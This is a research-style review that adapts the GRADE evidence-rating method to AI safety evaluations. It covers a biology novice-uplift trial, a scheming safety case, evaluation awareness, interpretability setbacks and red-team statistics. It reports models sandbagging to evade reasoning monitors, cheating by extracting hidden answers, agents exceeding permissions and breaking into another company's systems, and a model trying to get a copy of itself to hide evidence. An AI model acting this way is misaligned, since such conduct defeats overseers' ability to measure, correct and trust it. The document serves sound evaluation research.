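The GRADE Working Group, which maintains GRADE, set this precedent with modelling specialists, and even they left most of the detailed criteria for later. The group discourages modified versions of GRADE, but it welcomes criticism and suggestions and lets users rename the criteria. A version for AI would therefore need either the group's involvement or a name other than GRADE.

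### What AI researchers have tried

*Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, was an early attempt to label the strength of AI safety evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper assesses several kinds of argument a developer might use, partly by the maximum strength each could reach. Like the Canadian task force's levels, these labels describe a type of evidence, so they would not change if a developer's own test turned out to be faulty.

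Mai and colleagues followed GRADE much more closely, adapting its five reasons for rating down and using them to rate the main findings of their review. No standard tool existed for judging risk of bias in studies of machine-learning methods, so they built one. Its criteria include whether the compared methods had similar computing budgets and whether the researchers showed that the improvement came from the method they were testing. Of 2,184 studies with a comparison, 51% were at low risk of bias and 38% at high risk. In a pilot, two independent assessments agreed on the overall judgement for 77% of studies (kappa 0.66).

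Mai and colleagues rated the certainty of every comparative claim about performance as low or very low. One claim was that, across 20 families of methods, those that more often improved quality less often saved computing power. The correlation was −0.54 overall but only −0.13 among studies with a named journal or conference. They counted this difference as inconsistency, added concerns about bias and selective reporting, and rated the claim very low.

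The review also shows how awkward it is to choose a starting level, because it gives two conflicting rules. The main text says that comparative claims start at low because they are observational and each research team chose its own baseline. A note to the table of ratings says that ratings start at high and lose one level for each serious concern. The ratings fit the rule in the note. For example, Mai and colleagues listed concerns about bias and indirectness for one claim and rated it low, two levels below high. If the claim had started at low, it would have been rated very low.

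Their ratings may be harsher than Core GRADE requires. When they left out the 839 studies at high risk of bias, none of their main comparisons changed direction. Reviewers in medicine took similar agreement as a reason not to lower the rating of the colostrum trials. By that reasoning, the claim rated low could have been rated moderate. However, in nearly all the studies the researchers chose their own baselines, and leaving out the riskier studies did not fix that problem.

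By contrast, Rezaee (2026) decided against using clinical tools for assessing bias when he reviewed, in *The Illusion of Replacement*, whether language models can replace AI systems designed for particular kinds of data. He considered the clinical tools unsuitable because they assume that someone is measuring the effect of a treatment. His own tool has six questions, including whether the compared systems had the same information and whether anyone other than a system's inventors had evaluated it.

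Rezaee applied the six questions to 43 studies, which produced 258 ratings. He rated 32% as low risk, 13% as high risk and 55% as unclear. "Unclear" means that he could not establish the answer from the sources he had read, so it is not a criticism of the study. But reviewers who use Core GRADE have to call each study's risk low or high, and the result here would depend on how they treated the unclear ratings. Counting them all as low risk would make 87% of the ratings low, while counting them all as high risk would make 68% high. Unclear ratings were most common for contaminated test data (88%) and computing budgets (86%).

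One question in Rezaee's risk-of-bias tool is whether the researchers measured the ability they made claims about or merely something easier to score. Someone applying GRADE would treat the easier measure as a surrogate outcome and rate the evidence down for indirectness. A reviewer who used his tool for risk of bias and then applied GRADE's other criteria could easily lower a rating twice for the same flaw.

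Naik and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Algen.AI, rate a result separately from the certainty of the evidence for it, as GRADE does, though they did not set out to adapt GRADE. They score each of 40 features of an AI agent from 0 to 3 for quality. One feature is whether the agent waits for a person's approval before doing something consequential. A separate scale records the evidence, from documentation alone to independent testing. If a developer describes an excellent safeguard that nobody has seen working, the feature can score 3 for quality with evidence near the bottom of the scale.

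Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to the code and documents of 30 public agents. An agent cannot rise above the third-lowest of eight levels unless someone has demonstrated its safety features in actual runs, so none of the 30 rose above that level. For 12 of the agents, the language models used as judges lacked files they needed. Naik and colleagues reported a range of possible levels for each of these agents, which distinguishes what was not checked from what failed.

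The judges gave 27 of the 30 agents the same level when they saw the same evidence again, but only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same when the selection of evidence changed. GRADE ratings based on a prepared summary may likewise depend on which evidence the summary includes. Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they set the thresholds by their own judgement and have not yet validated the levels.

### A worked example: AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

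Many AI developers and governments worry that AI models could help people without scientific training make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial to address this in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of the time.

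The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The ratings below are illustrative. Hong and colleagues did not use GRADE. Suppose a government would regard 5 extra successes per 100 novices as important, a threshold invented for this example. The trial's best estimate is about 1 fewer success per 100 with AI, so the claim to rate is that AI adds fewer than 5. The government might ask whether that holds for the trial's own tasks and the models of mid-2025, or for making a dangerous virus with today's models.

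**Risk of bias.** The study's risk of bias does not seem serious enough to lower the rating. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. The participants did know, but their cells and DNA had to pass laboratory measurements, so enthusiasm alone could not have improved their results. Twenty-five people, split almost evenly between the groups, left early or missed too many sessions, and the researchers counted them as not completing the tasks. The researchers also lowered the standard for success in virus production after the study ended, but before they knew who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the study and advised on its design but had no authority over the design.

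**Inconsistency.** This criterion concerns differences between studies' results, so it can't apply to a single trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the trial with a later study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies measured different outcomes, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The later study used tasks on a computer, where an AI model can supply the answer, while the trial involved laboratory work such as keeping cells free of contamination, which a model can't do for someone. A GRADE reviewer would therefore rate the two outcomes separately and would not lower either rating for inconsistency.

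**Indirectness.** The evidence is direct for the trial's own tasks and models, but indirect for a dangerous virus and today's models. Participants used models from mid-2025, and received GPT-5 only partway through. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Rating the evidence down two levels seems right, because the models have changed and the separate tasks stand in for a complete project.

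The direction of the mismatch also matters. If newer models are more helpful, the trial understates the effect of using them, so it offers only weak reassurance. If it had found that the 2025 models helped novices a great deal, their age would hardly have mattered, since better models would probably help at least as much. Findings that a model is dangerous may therefore stay relevant longer than findings that it is safe. Old studies of glucose monitors have the same asymmetry.

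This argument depends on safeguards staying the same. The models in the trial had their safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. If the target question is about a public version with these filters on, a newer model could be less helpful to a would-be attacker than the older ones.

**Imprecision.** Only nine people completed the core tasks. The relative risk was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6 in every 100 novices succeed without AI, the interval runs from about 5 fewer successes per 100 to 11 more, and the upper end is well above the threshold of 5 more. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. "AI may add fewer than 5 successes" is therefore more accurate than "AI likely adds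 fewer than 5", which points to lowering the rating by two levels.

Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get more from the data. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is more precise than the main one, and more worrying because the best estimate now shows some benefit from AI. A reviewer who relied on it might lower the rating by only one level for imprecision. But the researchers chose this analysis after the trial had produced so few successes, so the reviewer might well take off a second level for risk of bias and reach the same final rating.

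**Publication bias.** The researchers registered the trial in advance and published a result that many people had not expected. That is reassuring about this trial, but a developer could run a similar one privately and never mention it. Without evidence that anyone has done so, a reviewer would record publication bias as undetected.

| | Trial's own tasks, mid-2025 models | Dangerous virus, today's models |
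|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Risk of bias | No change | No change |
| Inconsistency | No change | No change |
| Indirectness | No change | Down two levels |
| Imprecision | Down two levels | Down two levels |
| Publication bias | Undetected | Undetected |
| Certainty that AI adds fewer than 5 successes per 100 | Low | Very low |

A very low rating here means that this trial gives the government very little evidence either way on whether today's models help novices make a virus.

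Newer studies don't yet fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that the developer ran before releasing Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or another AI model, Kimi K3. Beam is more recent than the models in the laboratory trial, but a written plan is a much weaker stand-in for a finished virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, while acknowledging the small sample and one significant outlier. Comparing two AI models can't establish this by itself, because both might have helped. The small sample also adds uncertainty and doesn't show that there was no effect.

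A larger trial with current models would help, but developers might well release newer models before it finished. By the standard formula, researchers would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting 5 extra successes per 100, whereas Hong and colleagues had about 76. They would have to recruit these thousand novices and supervise them for eight weeks.

Researchers could save time by measuring how many people complete each intermediate step, because more people get that far and the trial would need fewer participants. In the laboratory trial, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and a statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. But getting further through a procedure is only a surrogate for finishing it, so the evidence would be more indirect, even though it would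 be more precise.

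## How should evaluation results be rated when models can recognise or game the test?

The novices in the biology trial had no obvious reason to hide their abilities. Developers can't assume the same of an AI model, because many models can recognise a test and some cheat on it. Reviewers have to decide how far this should lower the rating of the evidence, and whether it affects good and bad results equally.

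### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a model would need two abilities to do this: stealth on a par with the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is the ability to know and use facts about itself and its deployment. DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded from Gemini's poor results that the model lacked the abilities it would need.

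*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review that came close to a GRADE assessment of this evidence. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, and two of them weighed the test results. For each claim, the two judged how much more likely the results would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and chose one of five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, or disconfirmation.

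The evidence was judged on three dimensions. Proxy validity is whether the tests reasonably represent the ability in question. Benchmark performance is whether the model clearly did badly on those tests. Transfer is how far the results support a claim about the model in real use.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not reliably show the ability on DeepMind's tests | Moderate confirmation | Moderate confirmation |
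| The model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment | Weak confirmation | Weak confirmation |

The most informative stealth tests required the model to hide evidence of its actions or get prohibited content past a monitor. Another test involved breaking rules as part of a long-term strategy, but a model could fail it just because it was bad at planning. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests required the model to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. In deployment, a model might also learn about its situation from its instructions, memory or earlier sessions, which the tests mostly left out.

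In GRADE's terms, the drop from moderate to weak is mainly due to indirectness. But "weak confirmation" is not the same as "low certainty". A confirmation category describes how far the evidence should move someone's opinion, while a GRADE rating describes how sure they should be after considering it. Strong confirmation of a claim that seemed very unlikely could still leave it doubtful.

Barrett and colleagues considered using numerical probabilities but decided against it. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and because the tests overlapped, multiplying their effects together would have counted some evidence more than once. The main disagreements were also about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more exact arithmetic could not settle.

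The two reviewers found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but said that "the outputs were not directly useful". They recommend it if time permits. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a rating will help by itself, but it was only one attempt by two people. The reviewers also didn't know whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment, so their labels had no clear decision to inform.

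One of their objections applies to almost any test of what a model can't do. DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini might have been sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability, but did nothing to rule it out. If it was, its scores show the minimum it can do but give little information about the maximum.

### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A model has to recognise a test before it can behave differently in it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation was part of an evaluation. A record's score was higher the more often the model answered that it came from a test.

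The researchers measured how well these scores separated tests from real use with the same kind of index that Gartlehner and colleagues used for GRADE ratings. On this index, guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best. All three companies' models have improved since, so these figures may already be too low.

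Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models notice in practice. That assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also depend on details such as which model produced the record, which accounted for 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records. Every model rated records from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

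Testers can look for signs of awareness in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but models often don't mention it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six openly available models 1,000 questions from an honesty test. All six models' activations distinguished tests from ordinary conversations to some degree, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness.

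Larger models also show signs of recognising tests without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that activations suggested unspoken awareness in 6.5% of the model's turns in a behavioural test, while the model mentioned the possibility of a test in only 1.1%. For the later Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "significant" rates of evaluation awareness that the model does not always put into words.

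A model's awareness of being tested can be serious enough to stop an assessment. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model so often said it was being tested.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

A model may recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study which found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition. A high score on Li and colleagues' benchmark therefore does not by itself show that a model's test results are misleading.

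Researchers can check this by increasing or reducing a model's awareness that it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The results so far are mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one team found that changing awareness affected safety-related behaviour, but the size and even the direction of the effect differed between models. Another team edited the reasoning of openly available models to add or remove remarks about being tested, and found at most small effects on their answers.

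Anthropic tried suppressing the activations associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. A commentary on the model's safety report, *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company as finding "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects on other tests. This may be because the model behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But wondering whether a request is a test may also help the model spot misuse. In that case, suppressing awareness removed a safeguard that would have worked with real users too, and the original tests were a fair guide to its normal behaviour.

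### Can models hide what they can do?

Sandbagging particularly affects tests of ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes experiments in which researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra was able to underperform on evaluations without being caught. It was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to include anything incriminating.

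These experiments show that Astra can hide an ability when someone pushes it to, and OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from adversarial tests of this kind. The experiments provide no evidence that the model does so on its own initiative. But the common reassurance that a developer read a model's reasoning and saw no sandbagging means less if the model can sandbag without leaving signs.

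### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating distorts scores in the opposite direction, making a model look more capable than it is. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

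METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed how METR would check its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
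|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. As with studies of old glucose monitors, excluding questionable data made the estimate less precise.

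METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. The heart valve reviewers similarly turned to trials in other patients because the direct evidence was poor.

The three figures are more useful once someone chooses a threshold, and they are better evidence for a lower limit on Sol's abilities than for an upper one. If the question is whether Sol's time horizon is longer than 4 hours (an invented threshold), all three estimates are above that, as are the lower ends of both intervals. Unless METR missed a lot of cheating, the scoring rule gives no reason to doubt the answer. But if the question is whether the time horizon is *shorter* than 100 hours, the usual rule suggests that it is, discarding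 the attempts leaves the answer open, and counting them as successes suggests that it isn't. Certainty would then be very low.

The evaluation's independence is also in question, because OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

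### Bias, indirectness or exclusion?

GRADE has no rules for participants that recognise the study, hide their abilities or steal the answers. The following table shows one possible way to fit these problems under GRADE's headings.

| Problem | Heading | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The model probably recognised the test | Indirectness | Keep the result, and usually lower the rating of a pass by one level |
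| The model could have been sandbagging, but nobody has shown that it was | Risk of bias | Treat the score as a minimum, and consider lowering certainty that the model lacks the ability |
| The model was sandbagging | Exclusion | Leave the score out of estimates of the model's maximum ability |
| The model cheated on some tasks | Risk of bias | Score the cheating in more than one way, and lower the rating if the conclusion changes |

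Test recognition fits best under indirectness. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it suspects a test, the testers have correctly recorded what it did, but they want to know what it would do when it believes the request is real.

GRADE reviewers lower a rating for indirectness only if the mismatch is likely to change the result substantially, so evaluation awareness shouldn't automatically lower a rating. If testers have suppressed a model's awareness and its behaviour hardly changed, reviewers could leave the rating as it is. If the behaviour changed a lot, they could lower the rating by two levels. The evidence on current models is mixed, so lowering it by one level seems a reasonable default when nobody has checked.

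Suspected sandbagging fits better under risk of bias, because the score may be a wrong measurement of what the testers want to know, which is what the model can do. But nobody can completely rule out sandbagging. If reviewers lowered every rating merely because it was possible, nearly all evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be rated low or very low, and the ratings would no longer separate good tests from bad ones.

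Publication bias is similarly hard to rule out, so GRADE reviewers lower the rating for it only when they strongly suspect it. Reviewers of AI evidence could look for specific grounds for suspicion, such as a model that fails easy tasks but passes harder ones, or one whose score jumps after a little extra training. Finding no such signs is less reassuring if the model can sandbag undetected, as Astra can when pushed. In that case, reviewers could reasonably lower the rating by one level unless the developer has tried hard to bring out the model's full ability.

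Once someone has shown that a model failed a test on purpose, its score is no more useful than a fabricated one for estimating the most the model can do. Reviewers should exclude the score from that estimate, much as Cochrane excludes untrustworthy trials. Unlike a fabricated trial, though, the test is still good evidence that the model deceives its testers.

### Why a failure can keep its weight when a pass loses it

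Suppose a company wants to know whether either of two models would delete files without permission in more than 5% of runs. Testers run each model 100 times on office tasks (the figures are invented). Model A deletes files in 12 runs, which suggests a true rate of about 6% to 20%. Model B never does, which suggests a rate of at most about 3%. The testers then discover that both models usually recognised the test.

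If models are more careful when they recognise a test, Model A would probably delete files even more often in ordinary use, so the company can be at least as sure as before that Model A's rate is above 5%. But caution during the test might explain Model B's perfect record, so the company should be less sure that Model B's rate is below 5%.

GRADE already allows for cases where the likely bias runs against the result. The malaria trials of primaquine, for example, kept their rating for this reason. Some versions of GRADE even let reviewers rate such evidence up, so misbehaviour by a model that knew it was being watched could count for more than the same misbehaviour by a model that didn't. But most AI safety evidence has other weaknesses that rule out rating up, so in practice reviewers will usually just avoid rating it down for that bias.

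The argument works only if recognising a test makes models behave better. Li and colleagues point out that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. If Model A deleted the files because it had concluded they were fake, its failures would be indirect evidence too. Reviewers should therefore check which way awareness affects the model, for instance by comparing runs in which it did and didn't mention a test, or by suppressing its awareness.

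For tests of ability, the asymmetry is simpler. A model can hide an ability it has, but it can't demonstrate one it lacks unless it cheats or has already seen the answers.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

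Sol's failures are fairly strong evidence that it oversteps its permissions on tasks like these. Astra's perfect score could mean that it is better behaved, that it is better at recognising tests, or both. OpenAI's safety report says evaluation awareness limits what its results can show, and that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI also ran the two models on more than 54,000 simulated tasks based on how its own staff use its coding tool, which are closer to real work. Astra's behaviour triggered about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol's. The two tests measure different things, but a company deciding whether to use Astra should probably give this result more weight than the drop from 48% to zero.

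METR found Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, since they may have learned to avoid detection. It considers this plausible partly because OpenAI reported incidents in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

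Taken too far, this reasoning would make every result bad news. By Bayes' theorem, if failing a test would make someone more worried about a model, passing it must make them at least slightly less worried about the same thing. METR's position is consistent because it separates how the model behaves from whether anyone would notice if it behaved badly. Reviewers can avoid treating every result as bad news by stating before a test what result would reassure them and how hard the test would have to be for the model to recognise.

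### How much can a clean run prove?

Even if a model never suspects a test, a perfect score leaves some doubt because the number of trials is limited. Suppose a model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean run reasonably well, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

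(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, and after 50 it is about 6%. A GRADE reviewer would compare this limit with the threshold. If a developer wants to claim its model fails less than 1% of the time, 300 clean trials are just enough to avoid lowering the rating for imprecision. If the threshold is one failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 clean trials.

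*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts produce none | Clean prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
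| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Kaur examined eight test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. She concludes that existing suites are large enough to test for fairly common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, for which developers need other kinds of evidence. This means critics are wrong to call safety benchmarks worthless, but developers can't cite a clean run as evidence against a one-in-a-million disaster.

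Kaur also measures how far a result should change someone's mind by comparing an elevated harm rate with a rate half as high. If the elevated rate is 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. If the elevated rate is 0.1%, the clean run is only 1.3 times as likely, which is very weak evidence.

Kaur's most surprising claim is that a clean run can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts, this is true whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13%. But above about 0.27%, both results favour the lower rate. At an elevated rate of 1%, for example, testers would expect about five harmful answers, and at half that rate they would expect two or three. One harmful answer is fewer than either, so it also favours the lower rate, as Kaur acknowledges. A clean run therefore outweighs a failure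 that favours the elevated rate only in the narrow range between about 0.13% and 0.27%. For rarer harms, the failure is much stronger evidence.

A single failure can also show that a model has a dangerous capability, as when testers reliably get it to produce instructions for a weapon. No number of runs without such a failure would show that the model lacks that capability.

### When 300 trials are worth fewer than 300

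The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Test designers commonly write a few templates and produce many variations on each, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is how strongly results in the same group are correlated. If 300 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they count as roughly 158 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

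The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular test suites with about 9,000 real chatbot requests and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show that the tests differ from real attacks. But a developer who wants to apply the 1% limit to deployment needs a separate reason to think that the test resembles it. Testing more prompts of the same kind won't provide that reason, because the problem is indirectness.

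Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. Suppose a team of experts can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones (Kaur's illustrative figures). The team's failure with a new model is then nine times as likely if the model is safe as if it is unsafe. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to learn as much about a harm with an elevated rate of 0.1%. But if the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure is only 1.5 times as likely with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Developers often report how frequently an attack works, but this is of little use unless they also report how often it works on acceptably safe models.

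To estimate these rates, testers can test their method on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the results. Evaluation awareness complicates this check, because the known model may not try to hide its ability. If the new model does, the testers will overestimate their chance of detecting the ability.

Test awareness also undermines the 3/n rule. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test, its 300 good answers all depend on that strategy and may provide little more evidence than a single answer would. Adding another 3,000 prompts would then lower the calculated limit to about 0.1% without adding much evidence about how the model behaves outside the test.

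## How should interpretability findings be rated after negative results?

Developers want to look inside models partly because a model that recognises a test can change its answers, while its activations may still show what it is doing. Reading a model's written reasoning has also become less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can spot misbehaviour in that reasoning, had decreased in GPT-6 Astra.

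Interpretability research has had setbacks since 2025. Most of them undermine a strong claim but not a weaker one, so reviewers have to identify which claim they are rating before they lower its certainty.

### What the methods can show

To train a probe, researchers look for a set of weights that separates labelled examples, such as lies and honest answers. In simplified form, the probe's score for a new example is:

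s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the weight given to each one, and b is a constant. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes effectively detect sabotage, the researchers adjust w and b until falsehoods score high and other examples score low, without changing the language model.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate neural network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers label a feature, for example as "flattery", by looking at which texts activate it. A circuit explanation picks out a small part of the model that supposedly carries out a task. To find that part, researchers remove components, or replace their activations with those from another prompt, and see how the output changes.

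Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often claim more than their methods can support. They distinguish claims that two things occur together, claims that changing one changes the other, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Each needs stronger evidence than the one before.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
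|---|---|---|
| Probe | Someone can predict a property from the activations | The model uses that property |
| Sparse autoencoder | A set of features reproduces the activations well | These features are the model's own concepts |
| Circuit discovery | Changing these components changes the output on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism behind the behaviour |

Evidence for a claim in the middle column is only indirect evidence for the claim in the right-hand column, so a reviewer could be very sure of the first and have almost no idea whether the second is true.

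### Circuits that depend on the analyst

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. A circuit explanation would be of little use for this if a second analyst using the same tool on the same model would produce an incompatible one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether this happens.

Mahale examined how GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the kitchen, and Tom passed the salt to". Analysts looking for the circuit behind this ability have to choose, for example, how to remove a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale identified seven such choices, took every option from a published implementation, and registered the plan in advance. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers of the model perform the task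 and how large the circuit is.

Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement. Two combinations picked at random produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the model's early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers.

The circuits agreed hardly more than chance would predict on which examples they got right and wrong (kappa 0.015), and half of all pairs shared no more than about 4% of their connections. The low agreement counts against the innocent explanation that the circuits are different descriptions of the same mechanism, because they should then get the same examples right and wrong.

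The 73% figure overstates the problem. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which the statements mention and which analysts could agree on beforehand. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Circuits with up to 200 connections were also more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the method does find something. The rule for selecting circuits also discarded more than half of the combinations, and did so unevenly, so that one of the four ways of measuring the effect accounted for 52% of those that remained instead of the planned 25%.

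GRADE reviewers would classify this as inconsistency. If the claim is that early layers of GPT-2 small complete these sentences, lowering its certainty rating by two levels seems fair, because the two most common statements contradict each other. Testing more prompts wouldn't help, since changing the sample of prompts accounted for almost none of the disagreement. Agreeing on a standard way to measure the effect wouldn't be enough either, because 59.4% of pairs would still disagree.

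An ordinary circuit paper usually presents one analysis, so readers can't see whether the result would change under other reasonable settings. Medical reviewers can spot inconsistency by comparing trials, but reviewers of a circuit would have to ask the researchers to repeat the analysis with those settings.

The study covers one small model and one task, so it is itself indirect evidence about today's models. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model but has not yet run it.

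### Attention heads that passed three tests and failed a fourth

Attention heads are the components that move information between words in a prompt. Researchers may credit a head with a role, such as signaling that the operation is addition, if removing the head damages the model's arithmetic, a probe can identify the operation from the head's activations, and restoring those activations repairs the damage.

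*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a fourth, harder test. If a head carries the instruction to add, copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. Quirke tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. The main results include eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests, and all eight failed the fourth.

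In one case, restoring a head's activations had repaired 82% of the damage to a model's time arithmetic. Copying the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying them from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34. The copied activations had therefore carried over something general about the prompt and nothing specific to addition, although the 1.21 increase would have looked like a success without the comparison.

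A failed transfer is informative only if the test could have detected a successful one. Quirke's checks of this gave mixed results. A similar technique raised one model's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. It also worked in one of three versions of a small model built for the purpose. Quirke therefore doesn't conclude that no head carries such an instruction. The full test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task.

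This undercutting finding removes most of the support that the first three tests gave to the claim "this head tells the model to add". A reviewer could lower that claim's rating by one or two levels for indirectness. The evidence that the head matters for time arithmetic is as strong as before.

### Sparse autoencoders after DeepMind's results

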